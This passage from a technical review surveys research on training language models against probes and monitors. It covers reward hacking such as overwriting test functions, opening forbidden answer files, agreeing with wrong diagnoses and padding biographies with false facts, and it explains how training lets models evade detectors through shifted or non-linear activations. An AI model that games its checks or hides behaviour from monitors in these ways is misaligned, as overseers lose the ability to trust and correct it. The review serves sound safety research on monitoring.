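The reward can still make the model's answers worse. In longer runs, they turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as very harmless but were useless. Each result also comes from a single training run.

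The toxicity experiments of Wehner and Fritz also weakly favour using the probe indirectly. A probe helped when it supplied labels for DPO but made almost no difference when it was used in the loss. Using ten probes instead of one didn't help in either case. However, the two methods had different purposes, because the loss was meant to offset training on toxic comments. With so few test prompts, even the improvement under DPO could partly be chance.

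### Reward hacking

In the Countdown puzzle, a penalty on the probe's score stopped models from opening the forbidden file, and the effect carried over to a different task. Fel and colleagues gave the same models chess puzzles, with the best move in another forbidden file. The original model opened this file in 30% of attempts. Ordinary GRPO on Countdown raised the rate to 99%, while every model trained with the penalty opened the file in at most 0.4% of attempts. The models trained with the penalty also solved between 48% and 71% of the chess puzzles honestly, up from 26%.

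The "honest" Countdown solutions call for some caution because the prompt gave a range for the target number, and the target was always the lowest number in that range. A model could earn full marks by learning this pattern, and the probe would not flag it.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found evasion much harder to avoid. They trained Qwen3-4B in three settings where it began to cheat without encouragement. In a coding task, it could overwrite the function that tested its code. In a medical chat, it earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. When writing biographies, it could raise its score by adding facts, whether or not they were true. They repeated each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

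The experiments began with the coding task and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a detector flagged an answer. One detector was a probe trained on data from other tasks, and another was a much larger language model that judged the code. Both detectors were accurate before training. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the models became worse at solving the problems than models trained without the loophole.

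To see what was going wrong, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors that started from the correct label but made mistakes at random. Simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as or better than real ones of equal or higher accuracy. A model can't learn to exploit random mistakes, so training favours whichever behaviour earns more on average. Code that runs earns 0.5 points, passing the tests earns 3, and being flagged as a hack loses 3. With a 90% accurate detector, a hack earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3, or 0.8 points. If honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, they earn more, averaging 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3, or 1.25 points.

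By the same arithmetic, hacking earns more on average than honesty when the detector's accuracy falls below about 83%. If the model could solve half the problems, that threshold would drop to 75%, which may be why easier problems helped. Without any detector, all the runs on the hardest problems ended in reward hacking, but only 60% of those on the easiest did. These thresholds no longer apply once a model finds a hack that the detector always misses, because that hack earns the full 3.5 points however accurate the detector was before training.

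Models trained against the probe first moved towards hacks that it had missed from the start. Later, their activations also changed, so the probe gave lower scores to the same text. In the runs that Wong and colleagues examined, the language-model judge's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Three other judges not used in those runs lost 30 to 34 points on the same answers, so a second judge is not necessarily an independent check. More capable judges lost less accuracy.

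### Penalties, screening and better designs

Engineers can drop a flagged rollout from the training data instead of penalising it, which Wong and colleagues call screening. Screening with probes completely prevented the shift in activations, although the model could still learn hacks that the probe missed. Screening with language-model judges brought no benefit. Weak or rare penalties failed to stop the hacking, while strong ones led the model to learn mainly how to improve the detector's score. With the strongest penalty proportional to the probe's score, the model ended up giving almost only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

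Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the medical chat and the biographies. They made the detectors flag more answers, used easier problems, chose a more capable judge, and used screening with the probes. In the medical chat, the model then agreed with wrong diagnoses 22 to 23 percentage points less often than with no detector, which was about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biographies, the improved judge cut reward hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9 because the probe caught about 30% of the false claims that emerged during training.

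An earlier conference abstract of the same study reports that better designs cut reward hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The November 2026 version reports only that in some cases the rate fell to its level before training. The more cautious claim fits the results better, because the probe largely failed on the biographies.

Another study of the coding loophole had more success with a score from activations. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) computed a direction for taking shortcuts from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. They reduced a rollout's reward if it scored above its group's average along this direction. The share of answers that hacked the tests fell from 99.9% to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 15.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. With a penalty from a language-model judge instead, the shares were 31.6% and 23.6%. Wu and Tang write that they read the activation at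 the last token of the prompt, but all the rollouts in a group share a prompt and would get the same score, so their code presumably reads the response as well.

Wu and Tang also showed that a model's chance of solving problems honestly affects whether it hacks. Their models first tried to rewrite the tests, failed, and went back to solving the problems. They returned to hacking when honest solutions earned too little reward, and did so sooner when the researchers limited how many correct answers could count towards each update.

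### Where the studies agree and conflict

The studies broadly agree that for training to improve behaviour, the detector has to catch most of the unwanted behaviour, including the forms it takes later in training. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90% on the relevant data, and Wong and colleagues would accept more false alarms to catch more hacks. A high AUROC before training isn't enough. The model also needs a realistic way to earn reward honestly. The Countdown models had one and reached near-perfect honest scores, but the coding models mostly lacked one because they could solve only about a fifth of the hard problems at the start.

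They also agree that a probe used in the loss has to be updated as the model changes, but they differ on whether using its score in a reward avoids this problem. Fel and colleagues found that the original detector stayed fairly reliable when no gradient passed through its score. Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary reward penalty was enough to shift the activations away from the probe, and they note that this contradicts *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). *The Obfuscation Atlas* trained models against deception detectors in another coding task, where some stayed honest and others learned to evade detection. A reward doesn't act directly on the activations, but every update changes them, and a long run with a dominant penalty may favour changes that lower the probe's score. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model rules this out. Wong and colleagues didn't do so because they wanted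 to test probes on the model being trained, which is how they expect large developers to use them.

Wong and colleagues recommend screening when the detector is a probe, but when Fel and colleagues screened out the rollouts that opened the forbidden file, only one run in three stayed honest. Screening gives the model less information about the detector, and for the same reason it puts less pressure on the behaviour.

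DPO has a similar limitation. It was the safest choice in the lie-detector study because it explores so little that it rarely discovers how to evade the detector, but it may also rarely discover better behaviour for the same reason. After DPO training, the Llama model without refusals still scored 0.52 on the harmfulness scale.

It's hard to predict how the balance between better behaviour and evasion will change in larger models. Cundy and Gleave found that their lie detector's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.995 on a 70-billion-parameter model, but they also expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

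## Can the concept still be read after training?

Engineers often want to keep a detector running after they have trained against it. A chatbot that has stopped helping with dangerous requests might start again after further training or an attack, and a harmfulness probe could give early warning. But training changes the activations that the probe reads, so a probe accurate before training may fail afterwards.

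The main danger is obfuscated activations, which a detector classifies as clean even though the concept it looks for is present. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's activations can often be reshaped this way while the unwanted behaviour continues. Fel and colleagues prefer "circumvention" because "obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal, and gradient descent has no intentions.

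*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) gave early evidence that a concept can still be read after a network is trained to hide it. A small network was trained to judge the sentiment of tweets without encoding the writer's race, which the dataset's makers had inferred from location and wording. A second network, the adversary, learned to predict race from the first network's activations, while the first was trained to make those predictions fail. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about the same as guessing. But a new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished network's activations, reached 56.0%, and it reached 59.7% on tweets not used in the training. Without any adversary the figure was 64.5%, so training had removed only part of the information. Using five adversaries at once lowered the 56.0% only to 54.8%.

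The adversary kept learning throughout training, so continually updating a detector doesn't make its own score trustworthy. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that researchers must check the result with a separately trained classifier.

### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of how readable a concept is after training, based on how much engineers have to change the original detector before it works again.

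| Level | Detector | What it shows if it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | The existing monitor is still usable |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The layer has the concept in linear form, perhaps along a new direction |
| 3 | A new non-linear probe at the same layer | The layer has the concept, perhaps in a form that linear probes can't read |
| 4 | A new probe at another layer | The model represents the concept somewhere else |
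| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | The text shows the concept, whatever the first model's activations contain |

In the three-unit network described at the beginning, training could move the representation of asthma from the first unit to the third. The original probe would then read zero, but a new linear probe would detect asthma.

A failure at level 1 is therefore weak evidence that the concept is gone. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example without further training of the model. It deletes the directions in a language model's activations that separate one human language from another, then tests whether a probe can still identify the text's language. The original probe's accuracy fell almost to chance in some settings, but a probe refitted to the edited activations stayed above 99.7% in every setting.

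### How a concept moves to a new direction

When training penalises or deletes a concept at some layer, using that concept may still improve the network's performance on the task. Fel and colleagues worked out what gradient descent does in this case in a simple linear network.

Suppose a network should predict the sum of two unrelated features, u and c, each of which is 1 or −1. Its activation is (u, c), and the readout adds the two entries. Engineers don't want it to use u, so they delete the first entry and continue training. The weights that carry u into the activation now change at the rate

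−(Pw) · E[δu]

where Pw is the part of the readout that survives the deletion, δ is the prediction minus the target, and E is the average over examples. Here Pw is (0, 1). The network now predicts only c, so δ is −u and the average of δu is −1. The rate is therefore (0, 1), and a training step of size 0.1 turns the second entry from c into c + 0.1u. The network has begun to use u again after a single step, and a probe on the first entry can't detect it.

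The concept comes back along a direction that the readout already uses for legitimate features, so deleting it a second time lowers accuracy. In a small simulated network, a second deletion within the first 1,000 steps cut accuracy to between 42% and 56%, while a network that ignored the unwanted feature could have reached 61%.

The same thing happened on Waterbirds, the test with birds on misleading backgrounds. The penalty stayed on the original background direction while the network's background direction rotated away from it. Each update of the penalised direction reduced both the strength of the background signal and the readout's use of it, but both grew back when the updates were far apart. How often engineers need to update the direction depends on the learning rate and on how much the concept would still help with the task, so an interval that works in one training run may be too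 long in another.

### How a concept disappears from a layer

A network can also satisfy a penalty by no longer representing the concept at that layer. The gradient-times-input penalty makes this easy because it multiplies the readout's sensitivity to the concept by the amount of the concept in the activation, so training can lower the penalty by shrinking either factor.

On Waterbirds, this version made the activations for land and water backgrounds merge when the penalty was at the last layer and the direction was kept up to date. Even a new non-linear probe at that layer could not distinguish them. The plain gradient version left the background readable, and the original direction kept an AUROC near 1.0. At the last layer, the monitor stopped working in the versions that classified birds most accurately. At a middle layer, the original direction kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every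 version.

Whether it matters that a concept disappears depends on the network's purpose. A bird classifier doesn't need to represent the background, but a chatbot has to recognise harm to refuse harmful requests, and an engineer can't monitor a concept that the network no longer represents. Fel and colleagues found that simply blocking the gradient through the amount of the concept prevents this disappearance. Training can then lower the penalty only by making the readout less sensitive to the concept, and the encoder continues to represent the background.

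### How a concept survives in a non-linear code

A concept can also remain in a layer in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose an activation has two entries. The concept is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with all four points equally common.

The average activation is (0, 0) in both groups, so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction. A linear probe's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, which equals b ± (w₁ + w₂) when the concept is present and b ± (w₁ − w₂) when it is absent. For any weights, a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it half the time, counting ties as half, so the probe's AUROC is exactly 0.5, which is chance level.

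But the product x₁x₂ is always 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The next layer can also recover the concept. One unit computes x₁ + x₂, another computes −x₁ − x₂, and both replace negative values with zero. Their sum is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, so a linear probe on that layer would classify every case correctly.

Fel and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained an image model on Waterbirds with LEACE, a method that edits activations so that their average is the same with and without a concept. At the ninth layer, where they applied it, the original background direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe had 0.59, but a non-linear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers. The average activations for land and water backgrounds were equal, as LEACE guarantees, but the two groups spread out in different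 directions, as the four points above lie on two diagonals.

Anyone who checks a layer with such a code using only linear probes will conclude that the background information is gone, even though the layers above can still use it.

### Can updating the detector make things worse?

If a concept moves to a new direction during training, the usual remedy is to update the penalised direction. In a simulation by Fel and colleagues, the program found and deleted the unwanted concept's current direction every 20 steps. The network had one non-linear block before the deletion and one after it, and the repeated updates eventually led it to encode the concept non-linearly.

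For the first few hundred steps, the network rebuilt the feature in linear form after each deletion. It then switched to another encoding, roughly the unwanted feature multiplied by the legitimate ones. By 600 to 800 steps, accuracy right after a deletion was back to about 79%, nearly the best possible, compared with 61% for a network that ignored the feature. By then, a linear probe could explain only 12% to 27% of the feature's variation, while a non-linear probe could explain about 95%. All five runs gave this result.

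How often this happens is uncertain. In a single run of another version of the simulation, the feature moved into a non-linear code only when the updates came every 10 steps or fewer. With updates every 20 steps, it kept coming back in linear form.

The non-linear code was already present before training. A non-linear probe could read the feature almost perfectly from the untrained network after a linear deletion, because units that combine two inputs and cut off negative values contain something like the product of those inputs. Training strengthened this code, and the later block learned to use it. When the researchers removed that block, so that a linear readout came straight after the deletion, the network couldn't use the code and its accuracy fell to chance.

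An engineer can't tell from a linear probe alone whether such a network has stopped using the feature. Fel and colleagues suggest a behavioural test: delete the feature's current direction, measure accuracy immediately, and compare it with the best accuracy possible without the feature. If the measured accuracy is much higher, the network is still using the feature. The test is easy in a simulation, where the best possible accuracy is known, but in most real tasks engineers would have to estimate that accuracy.

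### What happened to probes in larger models

No language-model experiment so far has clearly produced a non-linear encoding. The changes have been mostly linear, and their size depends on whether gradients passed through the probe.

In their harmfulness and Countdown experiments, Fel and colleagues measured how well the concept could still be read after training. They report AUROC for harmfulness and balanced accuracy for Countdown. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on permitted and forbidden file calls, so guessing would score 0.5.

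| Probe | Harmfulness | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, before training | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Original probe, after training with gradients through the score | 0.58–0.64 | 0.57 |
| Original probe, after training with the score used only as a reward | 0.84–0.86 | 0.87–0.90 |
| New linear probe, after training with gradients through the score | 0.84–0.86 | 0.97–0.98 |

The harmfulness probe lost its accuracy within 50 updates, whether the probe used in training stayed fixed or was repeatedly refitted. Refitting keeps the training target current but does not keep the old monitor accurate. Training with a reward did much less damage, but on Countdown accuracy still fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90, which means five or six times as many mistakes.

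To check that the gradient itself was responsible, the researchers started with a loss that a frozen copy of the model computed from the text, then added a probe penalty on the changing model's own activations. The original probe's AUROC then fell to 0.67 on Mistral, a drop of 0.15, and to 0.74 on Llama, a drop of 0.10. This evidence is fairly convincing, although each harmfulness result comes from a single run. Wong and colleagues also used a reward penalty in their coding experiments and saw the activations shift away from the probe, so the advantage of a reward may not hold everywhere.

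Longer training made the damage worse. After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, the original probe on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87. A non-linear probe added only 0.02 to 0.04, about the same gain as in a model trained without any penalty, so there was little sign of a hidden non-linear code.

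Moving the old monitor to another layer would not have helped much. Training applied the penalty at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, because the gradient passes back through the earlier layers and changes them as well.

Movement of the concept direction is a poor warning sign, because a probe can still separate two groups after the line between their averages has turned a long way. The harmfulness direction turned by up to 62 degrees in training with gradients through the probe. It also turned by about 50 degrees in a Mistral model trained with a frozen copy's reward, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84 on that model.

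The sycophancy experiment penalised the model for relying on the concept, so the model could still represent it. The AUROC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe stayed perfect throughout. However, the test was easy because the researchers wrote both kinds of reply from templates, such as an apology for a mistake or a refusal to change the answer, and averaged the activations over that wording. Almost any detector should be able to separate them.

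Libon and colleagues also found that new linear probes worked after training. The table shows the AUROC of the best layer.

| Model and concept | Before training | After training against an updated linear probe | After training against 16 updated non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B without refusals, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
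| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The concept was still readable even in the models that had evaded a frozen probe. New linear probes scored 0.88 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama. Harmful and harmless activations had shifted together in those models, so a new boundary could separate them.

A probe would probably lose some accuracy even without a penalty. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared language models before and after ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes from the original models still worked on the text being judged, but only partly at the position where the model forms its answer. A fair test therefore needs a control model that had similar training without the penalty. In the harmfulness experiment, the original probe stayed at 0.87 in such a control, so ordinary drift does not explain the fall to 0.58–0.64 with the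 penalty.

### What a refitted probe needs

A refitted probe is useful only if its training labels are trustworthy. Suppose a changed model gives 100 harmful answers and the old detector misses 40 of them. If engineers use that detector to label the data for a new probe, the 40 missed answers will be labelled safe, and the new probe will learn to miss them too.

The experiments avoided this by using text with labels from another source. Libon and colleagues refitted their probes on the same labelled answers throughout training. Fel and colleagues tested the harmfulness probes on existing labelled answers and the Countdown probes on rollouts from the original model, running each text through the changed model to get new activations. This is a sensible way to measure a change in the activations, since the text stays the same. But it only tests whether the activations still reflect known kinds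 of harm when the model reads them, not whether a probe would catch the model producing a new kind.

A probe can score about the same before and after training without ever detecting the concept well. Libon and colleagues fitted probes on one set of lies and tested them on MASK, the benchmark that showed the model had become more honest. The AUROC was only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. A probe can also respond to the wrong thing. When asked about bombs, the trained Llama model wrote a harmless recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in that recipe. Libon and colleagues take this as evidence that the harmful concept is still detectable, but the probe could equally be responding to alarming words.

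High probe accuracy alone doesn't show that a model represents a concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. The standard check is to train a second probe of the same design on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy is due more to the probe's ability to memorise than to what the model represents.

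Comparing a probe with one trained on shuffled labels matters most for non-linear probes, which have more capacity to memorise. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used small non-linear networks as probes and counted a task as readable only if the real probe clearly beat the shuffled-label one. Without that condition, a task about object colours would have been wrongly counted as readable in all six models. An engineer who switches to a non-linear probe because a linear one failed should expect more false positives.

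If a model misbehaves in a way nobody has thought of, there are no labels for refitting a probe. An engineer might not know which concept to look for, and a probe for lying or harmful answers could stay accurate on its own test while the model misbehaved in some other way. The five levels don't solve this. At levels 2 to 4, someone has to choose the concept and supply examples, and at level 5, the separate model has to recognise the behaviour from the text.

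The experiments were also small by the standards of commercial training. The harmfulness runs lasted 50 to 1,000 updates on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in the sycophancy experiments had 32 billion. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for the largest models and longest runs. They also don't claim that moving, disappearing and non-linear coding are the only possibilities. A model might spread a concept across several layers or many words of text, where a probe that reads one layer at a time could miss it.

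## How does gradient routing decide where something is learned?

Gradient routing uses the label on each training example to determine which parameters that example may update, so that an unwanted ability is learned in a known part of the network, which engineers can later delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Penalising a detector's score relies on similar labels, but it can teach the network to evade the detector.

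### A mask on the backward pass

In each training step, a forward pass computes the output and the loss. A backward pass then works back from the loss through the layers, calculating gradients, which measure how much the loss depends on each intermediate value. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged and multiplies some of these gradients by factors that depend on the training example.

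Let D(a) be the derivative that the program uses for an intermediate value a, and let b stand for each value computed directly from a. The routed derivative is

D(a) = Σ_b α_ab · D(b) · ∂b/∂a

with D = 1 for the loss itself. If every weight α is 1, this is the ordinary chain rule. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient along that connection, and a weight between 0 and 1 weakens it. A negative weight reverses it, which pushes the parameters behind that connection away from learning the example. In principle, every connection could have its own weight for every example. In practice, Cloud and colleagues masked only a few layers and sorted the examples into a few groups.

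The masking takes one line of code:

x = m · a + (1 − m) · sg(a)

Here a is a layer's activation, m is the mask, and sg ("stop gradient") leaves a value unchanged but blocks gradients from flowing through it. The two parts of x always add up to a, so the next layer receives the same value it would have received without the mask. But the derivative of x with respect to a is m. The extra computation is negligible.

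Masking activations also changes the updates to earlier layers, because they learn only through the unmasked entries, and it doesn't stop updates to the parameters that multiply a masked activation in the next step. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead calculate every gradient as usual and then set the gradients of the protected parameters to zero. In their comparison on bilingual stories, this removed more of the unwanted knowledge than masking activations did, and it did less damage to other knowledge.

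### Absorption

If engineers can label all the unwanted examples, they could delete them from the training data. Routing is more useful when they can label only some, because the part of the network that the labeled examples are routed to may also learn what the rest of the network would have learned from the unlabeled ones. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

Suppose a model's output is u + v, the target is 1, and both parameters start at 0. Labelled examples may update only u. With a squared-error loss and a step size of 0.5, each labelled example moves u half of the remaining distance to the target, so u goes to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and, after ten steps, 0.999. A similar example without a label may then update both parameters, but the error is only 0.001, so v has almost nothing left to learn. If the engineers then delete u, the output drops to about 0 and the model loses the ability.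 If they had instead discarded the labelled examples and trained v on the unlabelled one, v would have learned the whole target.

Absorption is only partial if labelled and unlabelled examples are mixed together from the start. Every example then updates u, but only the unlabelled ones update v. If a fraction f of the examples is unlabelled and the steps are small, v grows f times as fast as u. Training stops when u and v add up to 1, so v ends at f/(1 + f), which is 0.09 if a tenth of the examples are unlabelled and 0.33 if half are. Absorption also depends on how similar the examples are. If u supplies only 0.6 of the target on some unlabelled example, v starts to learn the remaining 0.4.

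Real networks have to form useful features before anything like this can happen. According to Cloud and colleagues, training on the routed examples creates features that also lower the error on related examples, so the network is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere.

### Splitting a code by digit

The first demonstration used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from it. The inputs were MNIST digits, and the code had 32 entries. Digits 0 to 4 could train the encoder only through the top 16 entries, and digits 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16. The main decoder used all 32 entries for every digit.

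To check the split, Cloud and colleagues trained two more decoders on all ten digits, each using only one half of the code. Training these decoders didn't change the encoder, so they independently tested what each half contained, as a refitted non-linear probe would. The bottom-half decoder reconstructed digits 5 to 9 well, but produced nearly the same image every time for digits 0 to 4.

Routing did not achieve this alone. The loss also penalised the correlation between the code's two halves and the absolute size of its entries. The size penalty encourages the encoder to leave an entry at zero unless it is needed. The table shows the bottom-half decoder's average error per pixel.

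| Training | Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing without penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Both penalties without routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Size penalty, trained only on 5–9, no routing | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| No penalties, trained only on 5–9, no routing | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The last row shows why the split was difficult. An ordinary autoencoder never trained on a 3 can still encode one, presumably because digits share strokes. The size penalty accounts for much of the separation, since it produced a fairly good split even without routing when the network trained on only half the digits. Routing made the split possible in one network that handles all ten digits.

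Cloud and colleagues also split the internal features of an image classifier with 100 classes. The split worked, but the classifier became significantly less accurate, and brief follow-up tests suggested that the routing was responsible. Forcing a network to separate features it would normally share can reduce its accuracy.

### One word and its neighbours

The second demonstration used a language model with 303 million parameters and 20 layers. Each layer of such a model adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Normally no single entry has a clear meaning. Wherever the next word in the training text was "California", Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 through every entry except the first. All other words trained the model as usual.

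After training, they looked for the words whose output vectors aligned most closely with that first entry. "California" ranked first, followed by a fragment of the same word and then Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento. The 300 closest also included "almonds" and "Schwarzenegger", along with some words with no obvious connection, such as "villain" and "timeout". Changing this single number while the model was writing steered it towards writing about California. Four of the five published samples mention the state, often clumsily.

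None of the related words had been routed, so the effect clearly spread beyond the label. The result is weaker evidence that the model learned nothing about California elsewhere. Language models tend to give related words similar output vectors anyway, so fixing the direction for one word would probably affect the others too. The steering test also only adds to the entry, and a stricter test would delete it and measure what the model still knew.

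### Is absorption really happening?

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and routed the Spanish to a small part of each layer. They then gave the trained model new text with no masking and measured the gradient for each group of parameters, divided by the size of the parameters. Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the Spanish part than in the rest of the model, as absorption predicts. But in the rest of the model, the relative gradients from English were only slightly larger than those from Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

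They also estimated how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the model when some of it was unlabelled. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After they deleted the Spanish part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on just 965,000 Spanish tokens, which makes the leakage less than 1%. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters.

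The true leakage may be higher than this estimate. Removing part of a model can make it give Spanish words unreasonably low probabilities, which understates how much Spanish it has learned. The researchers corrected for this in their main tests on these stories but not in the leakage estimate, to simplify comparisons between model sizes.

In reinforcement learning, the case for absorption is weaker. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, routed reward hacks that a monitor had flagged and give three possible reasons why the rest of the model might not learn the unflagged ones:

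- A model that already earns full reward from a flagged hack gains little by discovering another, so it may never try the unflagged ones.
- The routed part may already make unflagged hacks likely, in which case each one produces only a small update anywhere in the model. The u + v example works this way.
- The routed part may take a larger share of each update because it already contains the relevant features. Ward and colleagues reserve the word "absorption" for this.

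They describe their evidence for the third explanation as weak. In exploratory tests on small models, the gradients separated less clearly than Shilov and colleagues had found. Which explanation is right matters to an engineer because the first depends on the model never finding a better hack.

### When the rest of the network depends on the routed part

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, are the main critics of routing by masking gradients. They tried to confine a language model's memory of repeated stories to one group of neurons in each layer. Repeated stories updated only those neurons, and all other stories updated only the remaining ones. The model learned more slowly and ended up worse than an ordinary one, even before they deleted the memory neurons. Deleting them made it worse still, and deletion did more damage the longer the model had trained.

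They attribute the damage to co-adaptation and prove that it can occur in a two-layer linear network. To see this in the u + v model, suppose u also contributes its 1 to a harmless example whose target is 3, and a separate parameter w supplies the rest. Training settles at w = 2, so deleting u leaves an output of 2 instead of 3. The mechanism is the same as in absorption, where the rest of the network learns only what the routed part leaves over, and it applies to harmless abilities as well as harmful ones.

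Their scheme was stricter than most uses of routing, because no example could update both groups. Cloud and colleagues let unlabelled text update everything. Shilov and colleagues also switch off the routed part in the forward pass for some text that they are confident is harmless. In the example, w would then have to reach 3 without the routed part. This removes much of the dependence, but it needs a second set of reliable labels.

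### Earlier modular networks

Networks with separate parts for separate jobs are much older than gradient routing. In a typical mixture-of-experts model, a learned router sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. Nobody chooses what each expert learns. Ghosal and colleagues cite work in which the experts specialised mostly by low-level syntax, so deleting one would not remove the model's knowledge of a subject.

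DEMix, which Gururangan and colleagues introduced in 2021, assigns each expert to a labelled domain such as medicine or law, and only that domain's expert runs in the forward pass. This prevents absorption. If an unlabelled harmful example goes to the ordinary expert, the harmful expert is switched off, so the output is v alone, the error is the full 1, and v learns everything. Cloud and colleagues tested DEMix and found no absorption. In gradient routing, by contrast, both parts can contribute to the answer even when only one is allowed to learn from it.

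*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) combines the two approaches. Each layer has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. Virology text runs through the core and the virology module together. It always updates the module but updates the core only with a set probability, which was 0.5 in the experiment with real scientific text. A higher probability makes the model better at virology but leaves more knowledge of it in the core. The labels determine all the routing, so there is no router to train.

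### Does routing escape Goodhart's law?

Cloud and colleagues claim that routing avoids the usual problem of a measure becoming unreliable once it is a target, because the labels never enter the training objective. If the reward penalises hacks that a detector flags, training favours hacks that it misses. Routing doesn't change the reward when a hack is flagged, so evading the detector brings no extra reward.

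The researchers tested gradient routing in a small grid where an agent could walk to a diamond or a ghost. They wanted it to seek diamonds, but they could tell which one it had reached only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares they were watching. An agent penalised for reaching a watched ghost learned to avoid watched ghosts but walk to unwatched ones whenever they were closer than the diamond. The agent trained with gradient routing earned the same reward for either square. It had two experts, one for diamonds and one for ghosts, and each labelled episode updated the expert for the square the agent had reached. After training, the researchers ran only the diamond expert. With labels for 5% of squares, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many.

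The labels entered the loss through an extra term that trained a gate to favour the expert matching the label, so this isn't a pure test of the claim. Without the gate, the experts' specialisation faded during training.

Ward and colleagues provide a better test. In one of their tasks, a small language model answers simple questions. When the question is about colour, the model earns a bonus for padding its answer with "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor flags all of these except "indeed". A model penalised for flagged answers learned to say "indeed" consistently. With routing, the full model kept padding its answers but didn't learn to prefer "indeed".

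The same contrast appeared with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on arithmetic puzzles where it could tamper with the code that checked its answers. The monitor caught only the crudest tampering. Penalised models stopped doing this and instead removed one of the checker's rules in about 26% of answers. Routed models continued the crude tampering, in up to 38% of answers before deletion, and did not develop subtler forms.

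Ward and colleagues add two equal sets of neurons to each layer. An ordinary answer updates both sets, but a flagged answer updates only one. Without a correction, a flagged answer would change the model's behaviour about half as much. "Actually" would then be reinforced more weakly than "indeed", so the monitor would in effect penalise it. To keep the monitor out of the reward, they double the update from flagged answers. They also have to modify the optimiser, the program that applies the updates, because the usual one rescales each parameter's gradients and would cancel the doubling.

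The evidence supports a fairly narrow version of the claim. Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties teach evasion, and their monitors followed simple rules, so the results don't show how routing would work with a language-model judge. In the small tasks, including the one about colours, they also penalised flagged answers when training the model with the routed part switched off. This brought back some of the pressure to evade, though on far fewer examples. Cloud also co-wrote the papers by Ward, Shilov and Roland, so most of the favourable evidence comes from overlapping teams.

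Engineers can also select for models that evade the monitor without putting it in the reward, by training several models and keeping the one with the fewest flagged answers. Among Ward and colleagues' conventionally trained models, a developer who ranked them by reward and flagged hacks would have picked a penalised model that actually hacked in 28% of its answers.

### Which labels have to be right

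Routing can tolerate missing labels better than filtering, but only if the labelled examples are similar enough to the missed ones that the network uses the same features for both. If a monitor flags only one kind of cheating, routing may not affect an unrelated kind. Ward and colleagues list this as a possible failure of their method.

A harmless example with a wrong label trains only the part of the network that engineers intend to delete, so deleting that part also removes anything useful the network learned from the example. Some of what the network learns from unlabelled harmless examples can also be lost, because they update both parts.

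If the method switches off the routed part, u, for safe examples, the most dangerous mistake is to label a harmful example as safe, because v then has to learn the whole target. Shilov and colleagues therefore label only text they are confident about as safe, which was a quarter of the English stories, and leave the rest unlabelled. In reinforcement learning, the mistake can compound, because a model rewarded for a hack while u is off will produce more hacks in later steps.

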